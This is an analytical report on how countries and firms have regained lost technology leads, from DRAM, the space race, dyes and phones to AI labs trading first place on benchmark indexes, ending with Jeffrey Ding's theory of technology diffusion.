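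Early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in markets that began after the Second World War. For instance, MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, and IBM, which later led the market, entered in 1981.

The comparison is biased toward the early leaders, because Golder and Tellis chose them for their success and chose the pioneers only for their date of entry. But the pioneers' record is poor even by itself. In the 16 postwar markets, the typical pioneer led for only five years, although a few very long leads raise the average to 12. Golder and Tellis did not select categories where pioneers had done badly. They deliberately included seven with famous pioneers, and the true pioneer was still first in only two of those.

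Some of Golder and Tellis's definitions are open to dispute. They counted a pioneer as a failure if its original brand disappeared, even if the owners had sold it to a rival at a good price. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) points out that many start-ups want to be sold this way. Golder and Tellis also named 3M's Thermofax as the first office copier and Xerox as a later arrival, but Lieberman and Montgomery think Xerox pioneered a separate market for plain-paper copiers. Depending on how broadly the market is defined, Xerox was either a latecomer that overtook the pioneer or a pioneer that kept its lead.

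Later studies suggest that being first helps only in some cases. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a Purdue University dissertation on industrial companies, found that pioneers outlived early followers when the new product was an incremental improvement, but not when it was really new. Franco and colleagues (2009) found that entering a new product generation early helped only companies with strong technology. Lieberman and Montgomery also cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before the first competitor appeared fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986.

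### How often a lost lead returns

Golder, Irwin and Mitra (2013), in *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence*, recorded the leading brand in 125 consumer categories in seven years between 1921 and 2010, and concluded that companies very rarely regain a lost lead. Of 500 comparisons between one date and the next, the leader stayed the same in 330 and a former leader returned in 18, according to *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*, an article from the Tuck School of Business at Golder's own university.

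Old leaders returned in 18 of the 170 changes of leader, or about 11 per cent. The article concludes that they return only 4 per cent of the time because it divides the 18 returns by all 500 comparisons, including the 330 in which the leader stayed the same. The first recorded change in a category could not count as a return, because the records named no earlier leader, so the share among changes that could have been returns is higher still. The dates compared were also between five and 41 years apart, so the comparisons miss any brand that lost the lead and regained it in between.

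A second dataset covers 883 categories in every quarter from 2003 to 2008. According to strategy+business' *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*, 1,004 brands regained first place within three quarters, 219 more in the next 13 quarters, and only four in the two quarters after that. More than four-fifths of the recoveries took nine months or less. However, the records cover less than six years, so they would miss a slow recovery by a brand that lost its lead in 2007. Many of the quick recoveries probably also came from two nearly equal brands changing places whenever one of them cut its prices.

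According to Golder, slow recoveries are rare because shops give more space to rising brands and large companies give them more money. A brand that starts to fall therefore gets less help just when it needs more. An AI company whose investors moved to the new leader would have the same problem.

Still, soap and breakfast cereal are imperfect guides to AI, because a brand can lead in sales without having the best product and most of Golder's categories change slowly. In Tuck School of Business' *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*, he puts the expected length of a lead at 11 to 16 years in mature markets and less for technology products. Contests over technology are more like the AI case, but there are far fewer of them.

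### American chips after Japan

American companies sold almost 62 per cent of the world's chips in 1980 and 37 per cent in 1989, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*. Japanese companies passed them in the mid-1980s. American companies lost the most ground in DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) lists the highest market share that each country's companies reached in each generation of DRAM, where a new generation holds four times as much data as the one before.

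| | 1K | 4K | 16K | 64K | 256K | 1M | 4M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 95% | 83% | 59% | 29% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Japanese companies | 5% | 17% | 41% | 71% | 92% | 96% | 98% |

American chipmakers had thin profits and no rich parent companies, so they cut investment in every recession and then had too few factories in the recovery. Japanese chipmakers belonged to large electronics groups that could keep paying for new factories in bad years. When a recession delayed American production of the 16K chip, Japanese companies took a large part of the market. For the 64K chip, they chose a cautious design that their existing equipment could make, while the Americans had trouble producing their radical new designs. Japanese chips were also more reliable, with defect rates probably between a half and a tenth of the American ones.

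All but two of the American companies that sold DRAM to others stopped making it in the mid-1980s. Many people in the industry feared this would ruin the rest of American chipmaking, because they believed companies learned to make every other kind of chip by making DRAM in huge volumes.

Washington responded with a 1986 trade agreement in which Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and to open its home market to foreign chips. A year later, the United States judged that Japan had not kept its promises and put 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese electronics. The agreement came too late for most American memory makers. It probably raised memory prices, which would have helped Japanese and Korean companies more than American ones.

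The other remedy was SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies formed in 1987 with $100 million a year from the government. In *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimate that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year. They think members were sharing work that each would otherwise have repeated. If so, cooperating saved the companies money, and it isn't obvious that they needed a subsidy to do it. The estimate is only marginally significant, according to *SEMATECH Revisited*, a book from the National Academies. In contrast, *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits federal intervention with rescuing the industry.

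Langlois and Steinmueller give more weight to skills American companies already had, and think luck mattered at least as much as strategy. After leaving DRAM, American companies concentrated on chips that were harder to design and sold at higher margins. Intel, once one of the biggest memory makers, turned to microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. Personal computers then became a huge market, and computers' share of chip sales rose from 40 per cent in 1989 to 50 per cent in 1996. By 1996 American companies made 72 per cent of the world's microprocessors and related chips, and Intel alone made 43 per cent.

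American factories improved too. The share of their chips that worked rose from 60 per cent in 1986 to 84 per cent in 1991. But the Japanese share rose from 75 to 93 per cent over the same years, so American companies regained the lead without matching Japan's manufacturing. The fear about DRAM also proved wrong, because companies could learn the same production skills by making other chips.

The United States regained the lead in total chip sales by 1993, seven or eight years after losing it, but it never regained the lead in DRAM. By 1996 Samsung of South Korea sold more DRAM than the two largest American makers combined. The American recovery therefore came from chips other than DRAM.

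### American rockets after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. The most useful measure of the Soviet lead is the weight each country could put into orbit. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms, and the next Soviet satellite, launched a month later, weighed about 500. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, reached orbit at the end of January 1958 and weighed 14 kilograms.

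The Soviet advantage came partly from having heavier nuclear warheads than the United States, a weakness that forced Soviet engineers to build a bigger missile, which could also lift a bigger satellite. The United States had meanwhile divided its rocket work among the armed services and given the satellite project to a new Navy rocket, Vanguard, which blew up on the launch pad in December 1957. The United States launched Explorer 1 on an Army rocket instead.

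Congress created the space agency NASA in 1958. Its budget grew to more than 4 per cent of federal spending by 1966, and it took over the Army's rocket engineers, who designed the Saturn rockets. In January 1964, just over six years after Sputnik, a Saturn put a heavier load into orbit than any Soviet rocket had. The Soviet Union still made the first spacewalk in 1965, but American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969 and no Soviet cosmonaut ever did.

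Strictly speaking, the United States overtook the Soviet Union in space rather than regaining a lead, because it had never been first. It is even less clear that the United States lost its lead in nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had ended the American atomic monopoly in 1949 and tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did, and American politicians spent the late 1950s warning of a "missile gap". But in 1961 American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen intercontinental missiles ready, fewer than the United States.

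### AMD against Intel

AMD and Intel both make processors for personal computers and servers, and the chips run the same software, so their speeds are easy to compare. AMD's processors were generally faster from 2003 until July 2006, when Intel released its Core 2 chips. Buying another chip company that year left AMD deep in debt. It spun off its factories in 2009, and its next major processor design, in 2011, was disappointing.

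Then AMD designed a new processor, Zen, from scratch, paying for it partly by selling chips for the PlayStation 4 and Xbox One consoles. The first Zen processors came out in 2017. In 2019 AMD moved production of its best chips to TSMC, whose factories had overtaken Intel's. By 2020, about 14 years after losing the lead, AMD had processors that beat Intel's on most tests of speed. Its share of server processors rose from around 1 per cent in 2017 to more than a quarter in 2025, although Intel still sold more processors overall.

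AMD could not have done this so quickly if Intel had kept to its schedule. For several years Intel sold chips made with much the same manufacturing process because its next one was not ready.

### British dyes and Nokia's phones

William Perkin, a chemistry student in London, made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856. Britain led the new industry at first, but by 1914 German companies made at least three-quarters of the world's synthetic dyes and British companies only a few per cent. Britain had plenty of coal tar, the raw material, and an enormous textile industry to buy the dyes, but Germany had many more trained chemists, and companies such as BASF and Bayer employed them in research laboratories.

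Britain did little to recover the lead until the First World War cut off its supply of German dyes. In 1915 the government lent money to a new company, British Dyes, and from 1921 Parliament banned most imported dyes. Within about a decade British factories were supplying most of what the country used. But Britain never regained first place in the world market, even though Germany had lost the war and its dye industry had lost many of its foreign patents and its foreign factories.

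The Finnish company Nokia sold more mobile phones than anyone else from 1998 until Samsung passed it in 2012, and at its peak it sold almost four in every ten. Apple's iPhone, in 2007, and phones that used Google's Android software, from 2008, then turned the phone into a small computer, useful mainly for the apps other companies wrote for it. Nokia kept its older software until 2011, when it switched to Microsoft's Windows Phone. Few people owned Windows phones, so few companies wrote apps for them, and the lack of apps put buyers off. Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft in 2013 and concentrated on network equipment.

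Nokia's phone business lost its lead even though it spent more on research in 2010 than Apple did. Its difficulty resembled the lock-in in Arthur's model.

### Intel and Samsung, still trying

Intel led the world in chip manufacturing for decades. It lost that lead in about 2018, when TSMC began mass production with a process roughly equal to one Intel had planned for 2016 but still could not make work reliably. Intel had tried to shrink its circuits unusually far in one step. TSMC also had more chances to learn, because it made chips for Apple and many other companies, while Intel made almost exclusively its own.

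In 2021 Intel announced a plan to introduce five new manufacturing processes in four years and to make chips for other companies. The American government awarded it almost $8 billion in grants in 2024, then took a stake of about 10 per cent in the company in 2025. Intel's most advanced process, 18A, went into mass production in 2025, and the first laptops with 18A processors went on sale in early 2026. TSMC began mass production with its competing process at about the same time as Intel.

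Intel has narrowed the gap with TSMC, but large customers have been slow to switch. Nvidia and most other leading chip designers still depend on TSMC. Eight years after losing the lead, Intel has not clearly regained it in either process quality or the amount of business it wins.

Samsung's fall was shorter. It had led the DRAM market since the early 1990s. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, it did so by entering each new generation of memory first, earning high profits before rivals arrived, and spending those profits on the next generation. That pattern broke with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), when another Korean company, SK hynix, became Nvidia's main supplier while Samsung's chips repeatedly failed to meet Nvidia's requirements. By mid-2025 SK hynix had about 60 per cent of HBM sales, and earlier that year it had passed Samsung in DRAM as a whole.

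Samsung redesigned its HBM, reportedly passed Nvidia's tests for one version in late 2025, and said in February 2026 that it was shipping the next generation, HBM4. Market researchers had Samsung back in first place in total DRAM sales by the end of 2025, less than a year after losing it. Much of the recovery came from rising prices for ordinary memory, which Samsung makes in large quantities. SK hynix was still ahead in HBM going into 2026. A new generation gives Samsung a chance to catch up because customers test every supplier's chips again.

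### What made recovery possible

| Lead | When lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | Mid-1980s | Regained in total sales after 7 to 8 years, never in DRAM |
| American rockets | 1957 (never previously first in space) | Ahead after just over 6 years |
| AMD's processor speed | 2006 | Regained after about 14 years |
| British dyes | By the late 19th century | Not regained |
| Nokia's phones | 2012 | Not regained, business sold |
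| Intel's manufacturing | About 2018 | Not clearly regained after 8 years |
| Samsung's memory | Early 2025 | Regained in DRAM within a year, not in HBM by early 2026 |

Every country or company that recovered still had a team that could do the hard part of the work. American chip companies kept designing processors while they lost the memory market. AMD had experienced processor designers and the legal right to make chips that ran Intel's software. The United States had missile programmes in all three armed services when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Britain, by contrast, had to train chemists and build factories before it could compete. But skill was not enough for Nokia, whose engineers were better at making phones than small computers.

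Suppliers mattered as much as skills in AMD's recovery. AMD had given up its own factories, but it could have its chips made in TSMC's, which were the best in the world. If TSMC had worked only for Intel, Zen might have been a good design that nobody could manufacture competitively. An American AI company that fell behind a Chinese one would be in a similar position to AMD, since it could still get the best chips.

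A new generation of products can end a lead as easily as restore one. Personal computers raised the value of the chips that American companies were good at, but smartphones lowered the value of Nokia's skills, and high-bandwidth memory did the same to Samsung's. Lieberman and Montgomery give another example, the Digital Equipment Corporation, which pioneered the minicomputer and collapsed when personal computers replaced it. The outcome depends on whether the new product rewards skills that the former leader still has, which few people can predict. American chip companies left the memory business because they were losing money, and the products they moved into became the most valuable part of the industry only later.

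Government money worked best in the space race, where the government was also the customer and could decide exactly what to buy. In Britain, loans and an import ban created a dye industry that could survive at home but could not beat the Germans abroad. SEMATECH received only $100 million a year from the government, and economists still disagree about what it achieved. Intel has received far more, but it also has to win customers who can choose TSMC instead.

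The size of the home market is the weakest of these explanations. Demand from American computer makers helped American chip companies, but Britain lost its lead in dyes despite having one of the world's largest textile industries.

Most recoveries also depended on the new leader running into trouble. Intel's manufacturing problems let AMD overtake it. Japanese memory makers lost business to Samsung and other Korean companies, which had copied Japan's strategy of investing heavily in large factories. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights. Recoveries are hard to forecast partly because a follower cannot control its rival's mistakes.

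*First to Market, First to Fail*, a later paper by Tellis and Golder, credited lasting leaders with five qualities: vision, persistence, commitment, innovation and the use of existing assets. Such lists have limited value for prediction because the outcome affects how people judge these qualities. If Nokia had succeeded with its old software, its decision to keep it would have looked like persistence.

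### What a list of famous cases can show

People remember spectacular collapses and comebacks, so any list of well-known cases is a biased sample. Selection also skewed a 1983 report in Advertising Age that 19 of 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923 were still first 60 years later. Golder found that the original survey covered 100 categories and that the magazine had chosen 25 that supported its story. According to NYU Stern's *What History Teaches Us about the Endurance of Brands*, he found that only 23 per cent of the 1923 leaders on the full list were still first in 1997, and 28 per cent had disappeared. These figures are rough, because the 1923 survey asked students which brand they thought of first, while the 1997 ranking used sales.

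The seven cases in the table have the same weakness. Adding American television manufacturers, which never recovered, or Apple, which nearly went bankrupt in 1997 and later became the world's most valuable company, would change the proportion of recoveries, so three or four out of seven is not a success rate. The cases do show that countries and companies can regain first place in advanced technology, sometimes after more than a decade. Whether a lead counts as regained can depend on the measure. Over the same years, the American chip industry regained its lead overall but not in DRAM.

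These cases are weaker evidence about a deliberate slowdown, because none of the leaders chose to stop. They lost their leads while competing as hard as they could, usually because a rival found a better method or because they made a bad decision. A leader that pauses on purpose might have neither problem, but it might lose staff and practice that the companies above kept.

The other difficulty is time, since the recoveries other than Samsung's took between six and 14 years. That was quick enough for American chip companies, whose customers were still there when they returned. A country that lost the lead in AI to a rival that could use it for conquest might not have six years to regain it.

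## Google's recovery after ChatGPT and other reversals among AI companies

Google fell behind in AI at the end of 2022 and had the highest-scoring model 28 months later. AMD and the American chipmakers took much longer to recover. But Google held first place for only 16 days, and has since regained and lost it twice, once on Epoch AI's index and once on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Ahead in research, behind in products

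Google researchers invented the Transformer in 2017. By 2022, Google and DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014, had trained some of the world's largest language models without releasing them. Google was probably the leader in AI research, but whether it had the best model is less clear. Epoch AI scores GLaM, which Google announced in December 2021, at 109, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI released a month later, at 105. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then scored 119 in March 2022, and Google's PaLM scored 115 in April. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models with confidence, since the margin of error for PaLM alone runs from 99 to 119.

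OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by common estimates it had 100 million users about two months later. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December and moved staff onto AI products. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement that contained a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

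In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The two groups had been training separate language models and competing for the same chips. The merged group, Google DeepMind, put its effort into a single family of models called Gemini.

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, nine months after OpenAI's GPT-4. The version Google put into Bard scored only about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores show how Google's position changed after that.

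| Google model | Released | Score | Best rival model at the time | Google's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | May 2023 | 114.7 | GPT-4 | −11.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Dec 2023 | 116.9 | GPT-4 | −9.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 | GPT-4o | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Feb 2025 | 135.6 | o1 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | o1 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro | +2.8 |
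| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex | −1.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Aug 2026 | 157.1 | Claude Fable 5 | −5.4 |

Google had almost caught up by May 2024, then fell back when OpenAI introduced reasoning models that September. It recovered by adopting the same approach. Its early reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 136 in January 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than eight points higher ten weeks later.

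### Two short leads in 2025

Google's first lead ended on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. Its second began on 18 November, when it released Gemini 3 Pro. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red, three years after Google had declared one. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro ten days later and regained the lead. A new model takes months to develop, so OpenAI must have started work on GPT-5.2 before the code red, though the code red may have sped up the release.

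Google's second lead may have lasted longer than those 23 days. An earlier edition of the scores, which did not include GPT-5.2 Pro, put Gemini 3 Pro two points above the ordinary GPT-5.2. If that edition was right and GPT-5.2 Pro doesn't count, Google stayed ahead until February 2026. In either case, Gemini 3 Pro's margin of error overlapped with those of its closest rivals.

### A missed release and Gemini 4

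Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but missed the date and eventually shelved the model. The Blaze's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026) reports that analysts began to question whether Google still belonged at the frontier. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly replied in July that Google would be at the frontier when Gemini 4 came out.

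In the meantime Google relied on its Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper. In August the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored about the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3, a level that American rivals had passed more than five months earlier. For a while Google was about as far behind the best American models as China was.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced the company's next flagship model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 30 September. Only selected cyber-defence organisations could use Argon until 13 October, when Google opened it to the public. Google claimed that Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which tests finance, coding, legal and tax work (Newsroom America, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, 2026). In a comparison cited by The Blaze, Argon was best at business, legal and financial tasks but worse than Claude and Meta's Muse at command-line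 work.

Google regained first place on a general index with a larger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 points on 28 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Carbon came first in four of the index's nine tests, but it did worse than models from Meta, xAI and Moonshot in a test of office work.

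Xataka's *Google tuvo el mejor modelo de IA durante trece días* reports that Carbon stayed first for 13 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. For most of that time, only selected companies and security specialists could use Carbon. Google then released a cheaper model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) puts Neon third with 61 points, one behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Fable 5.2.

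### What Google recovered with

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has used them since 2015. It trains Gemini on them, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do. Low running costs may partly explain Google's prices. Xataka reports that Carbon will cost half as much as Fable 5.2 per word once a launch discount ends. Google could also be accepting thin profits to win customers.

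Alphabet could pay for all this itself, while OpenAI had to raise money from investors. Alphabet had revenue of about $283 billion in 2022 and a profit of about $60 billion, most of it from advertising. Google also had data that few others could match, including its index of the web and the videos on YouTube.

Google already employed many of the best AI researchers, and it could afford to rehire some who had left. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors. He then helped lead the Gemini project.

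However, Google already had all these advantages when ChatGPT came out, so they can't by themselves explain Google's recovery. After 2022, Google changed how it used them. It combined two research groups, prioritized one family of models and released the results to customers quickly, even when they were embarrassing.

Like Google, Amazon has its own chips, a huge business to fund research and many customers. But its Nova Pro model scored 124 in December 2024, almost 13 points below the best OpenAI model. Chips and money are not always enough to produce a leading model, though Amazon had less reason to try as hard because it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

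### Better models and more users

Google recovered in model quality before it recovered in users. In October 2025 OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Google said that 650 million used the Gemini app every month. The gap was larger than these numbers suggest, because a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month.

But Gemini was growing faster. ChatGPT's estimated share of visits to chatbot websites fell from almost 90% to about two-thirds during 2025, while Gemini's rose from about 5% to about 20%. Better models probably helped, but so did Google's ability to promote Gemini through Search, Android and Chrome. By mid-2025 the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results had two billion monthly users, many of whom had never chosen to use an AI product. In January 2026 Apple agreed to use Gemini in a new version of Siri, which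 will give Google more users.

Distribution seems to matter much less for quality. Anthropic has no search engine or phone software, yet it has been ahead of Google for much of the time since 2024. Higher quality also doesn't guarantee the most users, since ChatGPT kept the most users in both periods when Gemini had the higher score. A company that regains first place in quality may therefore take years to regain first place in the market, or may never do so.

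### Who has led since GPT-4

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days. According to Epoch AI, none of the 17 models that led between then and June 2026 held the lead for 100 days.

Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 also show 17 changes in the leading model, but in eight of them OpenAI was replacing its own model. In the other nine, the lead passed among only three companies. The table runs from the end of GPT-4's lead on 29 February 2024 to 1 September 2026.

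| Company | Separate periods in first place | Total days in first place | Time taken to regain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 668 | 16, 23, 40 and 84 days |
| Anthropic | 3 | 208 | 72 days and 21 months |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 7 months |

OpenAI was first 73 per cent of the time. Companies held first place for a median of 12 weeks at a time, and individual models for about seven. Anthropic's latest period in first place had not ended by 1 September.

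Every company that led the index after GPT-4 came out has lost first place and regained it at least once, but half of this turnover could be noise because the scores are so close. When Anthropic returned to first place in June 2026, for example, Epoch AI initially scored Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, according to ProPakistani. A later edition put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and by September Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8 points.

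Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the Artificial Analysis index at the start of September. Google led the new version of the index from 28 October, and Anthropic regained the lead about two weeks later. These periods can't simply be added to the table above because they come from a different index.

### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, is younger than its rivals. Its Claude 2 was almost seven points behind GPT-4 in July 2023, but Claude 3 Opus took first place seven months later. Anthropic lost the lead in September 2024 and regained it 21 months later.

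Anthropic was never far behind during those 21 months. Each of its new flagship models came out within about four points of the leader, or three to four months of progress. Anthropic could also rent the chips it needed from Amazon and Google, both of which had invested in it, so Google supplied and partly owned one of the two companies that were beating Google. A follower doesn't need its own chips if another company will rent them out, and investors will keep funding it while its products sell.

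xAI shows how quickly a newcomer with enough money can approach the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out. It raised about $12 billion in 2024 and built one of the world's largest clusters of AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2025, its Grok 4 model scored only 0.6 points below OpenAI's o3-pro.

xAI has not reached first place on the index, however, and it fell back afterwards. Grok 4.3 was more than nine points behind the leader in April 2026, and Grok 4.6 was six behind in August. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Grok 4's training used over seven times as much computation as GPT-5's, yet GPT-5 scored three points higher a month later. Both estimates are speculative, but they suggest that a company can't simply buy the lead with compute.

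Meta came close to the frontier and then fell behind. In July 2024 its open-weight model Llama 3.1 was only one point behind the leader, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, was almost 12 points behind. Meta responded by paying $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run a new AI laboratory. It also offered very large pay packages to researchers at rival companies.

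Meta released nothing better for a year. In early April 2026, its best model was at a level that OpenAI had passed almost 19 months earlier. Muse Spark, released on 8 April, cut the lag to less than five months. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among AI companies in September, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Google. But in Hindustan Times's November comparison, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 50, nine points below Carbon. Meta's spending has returned it to the group of leading companies, but not to first place.

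### The companies that dropped out

Most companies that built language models in 2023 are no longer competing for first place. Epoch AI's list includes 2023 models from 16 named organisations, nine of which have no models on it from 2025 or 2026. The nine include Stability AI, Salesforce, Baichuan, 01.AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and MosaicML, which Databricks bought in 2023. An organisation missing from the list may still be building models, because Epoch AI doesn't score every one.

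Inflection AI shows how quickly a well-funded company can leave the race. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and said in March 2024 that its latest model was close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. 01.AI, one of the best-known Chinese start-ups, gave up training very large models and began building products on other companies' models.

The French company Mistral has kept releasing models but has fallen further behind. Mistral Large 2 was 2.5 points below the leader in July 2024. Mistral's best model on Epoch AI's list, released in April 2026, was 19 points below, and OpenAI had passed that model's level 16 months earlier. Mistral has raised much less money than the American companies. It still sells models to customers who care about privacy or want a European supplier.

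### What the turnover can show

The 17 changes of leader include only companies that took the lead and leave out those that gave up on the way, so they don't show that any company can return to the top. Even if former leaders often regain the lead, that isn't good evidence that a company far behind can recover.

Most companies that regained the lead had also not fallen far behind. When OpenAI lost first place to Google in November 2025, it was less than three points behind and already had its next model nearly ready. Companies that fell more than ten points behind are a fairer test. Google was 11.5 points behind in May 2023 and led within two years. Meta fell equally far behind in 2025 and has closed about half of the gap. Amazon's Nova Pro was even further behind, and Amazon has not had a leading model since. Mistral's gap has kept growing. Only one of these four companies has fully recovered,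 but four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the companies were not all trying equally hard.

The cases of Google, Meta, Amazon and Mistral suggest that money and chips are necessary for recovering a lost position in AI, but not sufficient. Google and Meta could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on catching up, but Mistral could not. Amazon had the money but no comparable research team, and it could also benefit from AI through Anthropic. Only Google had all the inputs, an experienced team and a strong reason to use them, since ChatGPT threatened its main business.

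An American company that fell behind a Chinese one would be more like Google than Mistral if it kept its chips, staff and funding. But Google could rehire a researcher like Shazeer from a start-up a few miles away. It could also learn from rivals who published some of their work, sold access to their models and hired from the same pool of people. American companies would have much less opportunity to do either if the leading Chinese company kept its best models and researchers at home.

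## Being first to invent and being first to use

Google regained first place in model quality while ChatGPT still had more users. A country can also be the best at making a technology while other countries use it more. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that power has gone to the countries that spread new technologies most widely, which often did not invent them.

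Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes about general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. They do little for an economy at first, because companies have to reorganise around them and workers have to learn to use them. Ding thinks this can take decades, and that countries get through it fastest if they train many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), he calls the ability to create something new to the world "innovation capacity" and the ability to spread it through the economy "diffusion capacity".

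### Ding's three industrial revolutions

Ding rejects the theory that a country becomes dominant by controlling a few new industries. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's claim that great powers historically rose through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". In this theory, a country that owns the main inventions in a fast-growing industry can charge the rest of the world high prices and spend the profits on the next industry. Its government should therefore fund advanced research and stop its best technology from leaking abroad. If Ding is right, training more engineers would matter more than either policy.

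Both theories can explain Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, since Britain invented many of the new machines and also used them widely. Ding emphasises their wide use. Mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, and trade associations, which put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs, helped machinery spread to many industries.

The United States is a better test, because it overtook Britain without being the main inventor. According to a New Yorker summary of Ding's evidence, American companies pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. Germany had the stronger chemical industry, including the dye makers that beat Britain's. Ding attributes American success to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which manufacturers could use for products as different as guns and sewing machines.

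Japan is the hardest case to explain with the rival theory. By that theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States, because its companies dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s. But American companies used computers in more parts of the economy, and American productivity grew quickly in the 1990s.

### What the reviewers doubt

Drezner reviewed Ding's book and agreed that scholars had paid too much attention to leading industries, but he complained that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answered that researchers can get some idea by counting how many different fields mention a technology in patents. The exchange appears in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply from Ding.

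Another reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States mainly because it was too small. He says Japan had about a third of America's population in the 1990s, but it had about half, as Ding points out. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because its output per person peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output at 71 per cent.

The 85 per cent and 71 per cent figures for Japan can't be based on the same exchange rate. Half as many people, each producing 85 per cent as much, would produce about 43 per cent of the American total. The 71 per cent is higher because the yen was expensive at the time, so Kang's objection is stronger than Ding allows. The objection also matters for China, which has four times the American population and could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding puts China's economy at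 65 per cent of America's, but it is already larger after adjusting for local prices.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding identifies good training systems partly by seeing which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify exactly what such a system looks like. He also compares computer adoption across many countries with how well they trained software engineers. This comparison can test whether training helps a technology spread, but not whether that spread makes a country powerful. His only evidence that it does is a few historical cases, which differ in many other ways.

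Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that his argument is about long-run economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

### China's plan to put AI everywhere

American companies build the best AI models, and Ding thinks the United States is also better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because it has a wider base of people with the right skills. The Wire China summarizes his view as "the U.S., not China, is better at diffusing key technologies". Many people in Washington believe the opposite. According to Qian, they reason that the United States is good at the frontier and China is good at everything else, so a slowdown would take away America's only advantage.

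The best-known evidence for China's strength in using AI is AI Plus, a plan that China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government, and cooperation with other countries. Factories are to use AI in everything from design to production, and farms are to use drones and robots. In public services, the plan promotes AI for diagnosing patients, teaching, handling government paperwork and giving early warning of disasters. As the South China Morning Post notes, the plan does not pursue artificial general intelligence, but it calls for better models and chips.

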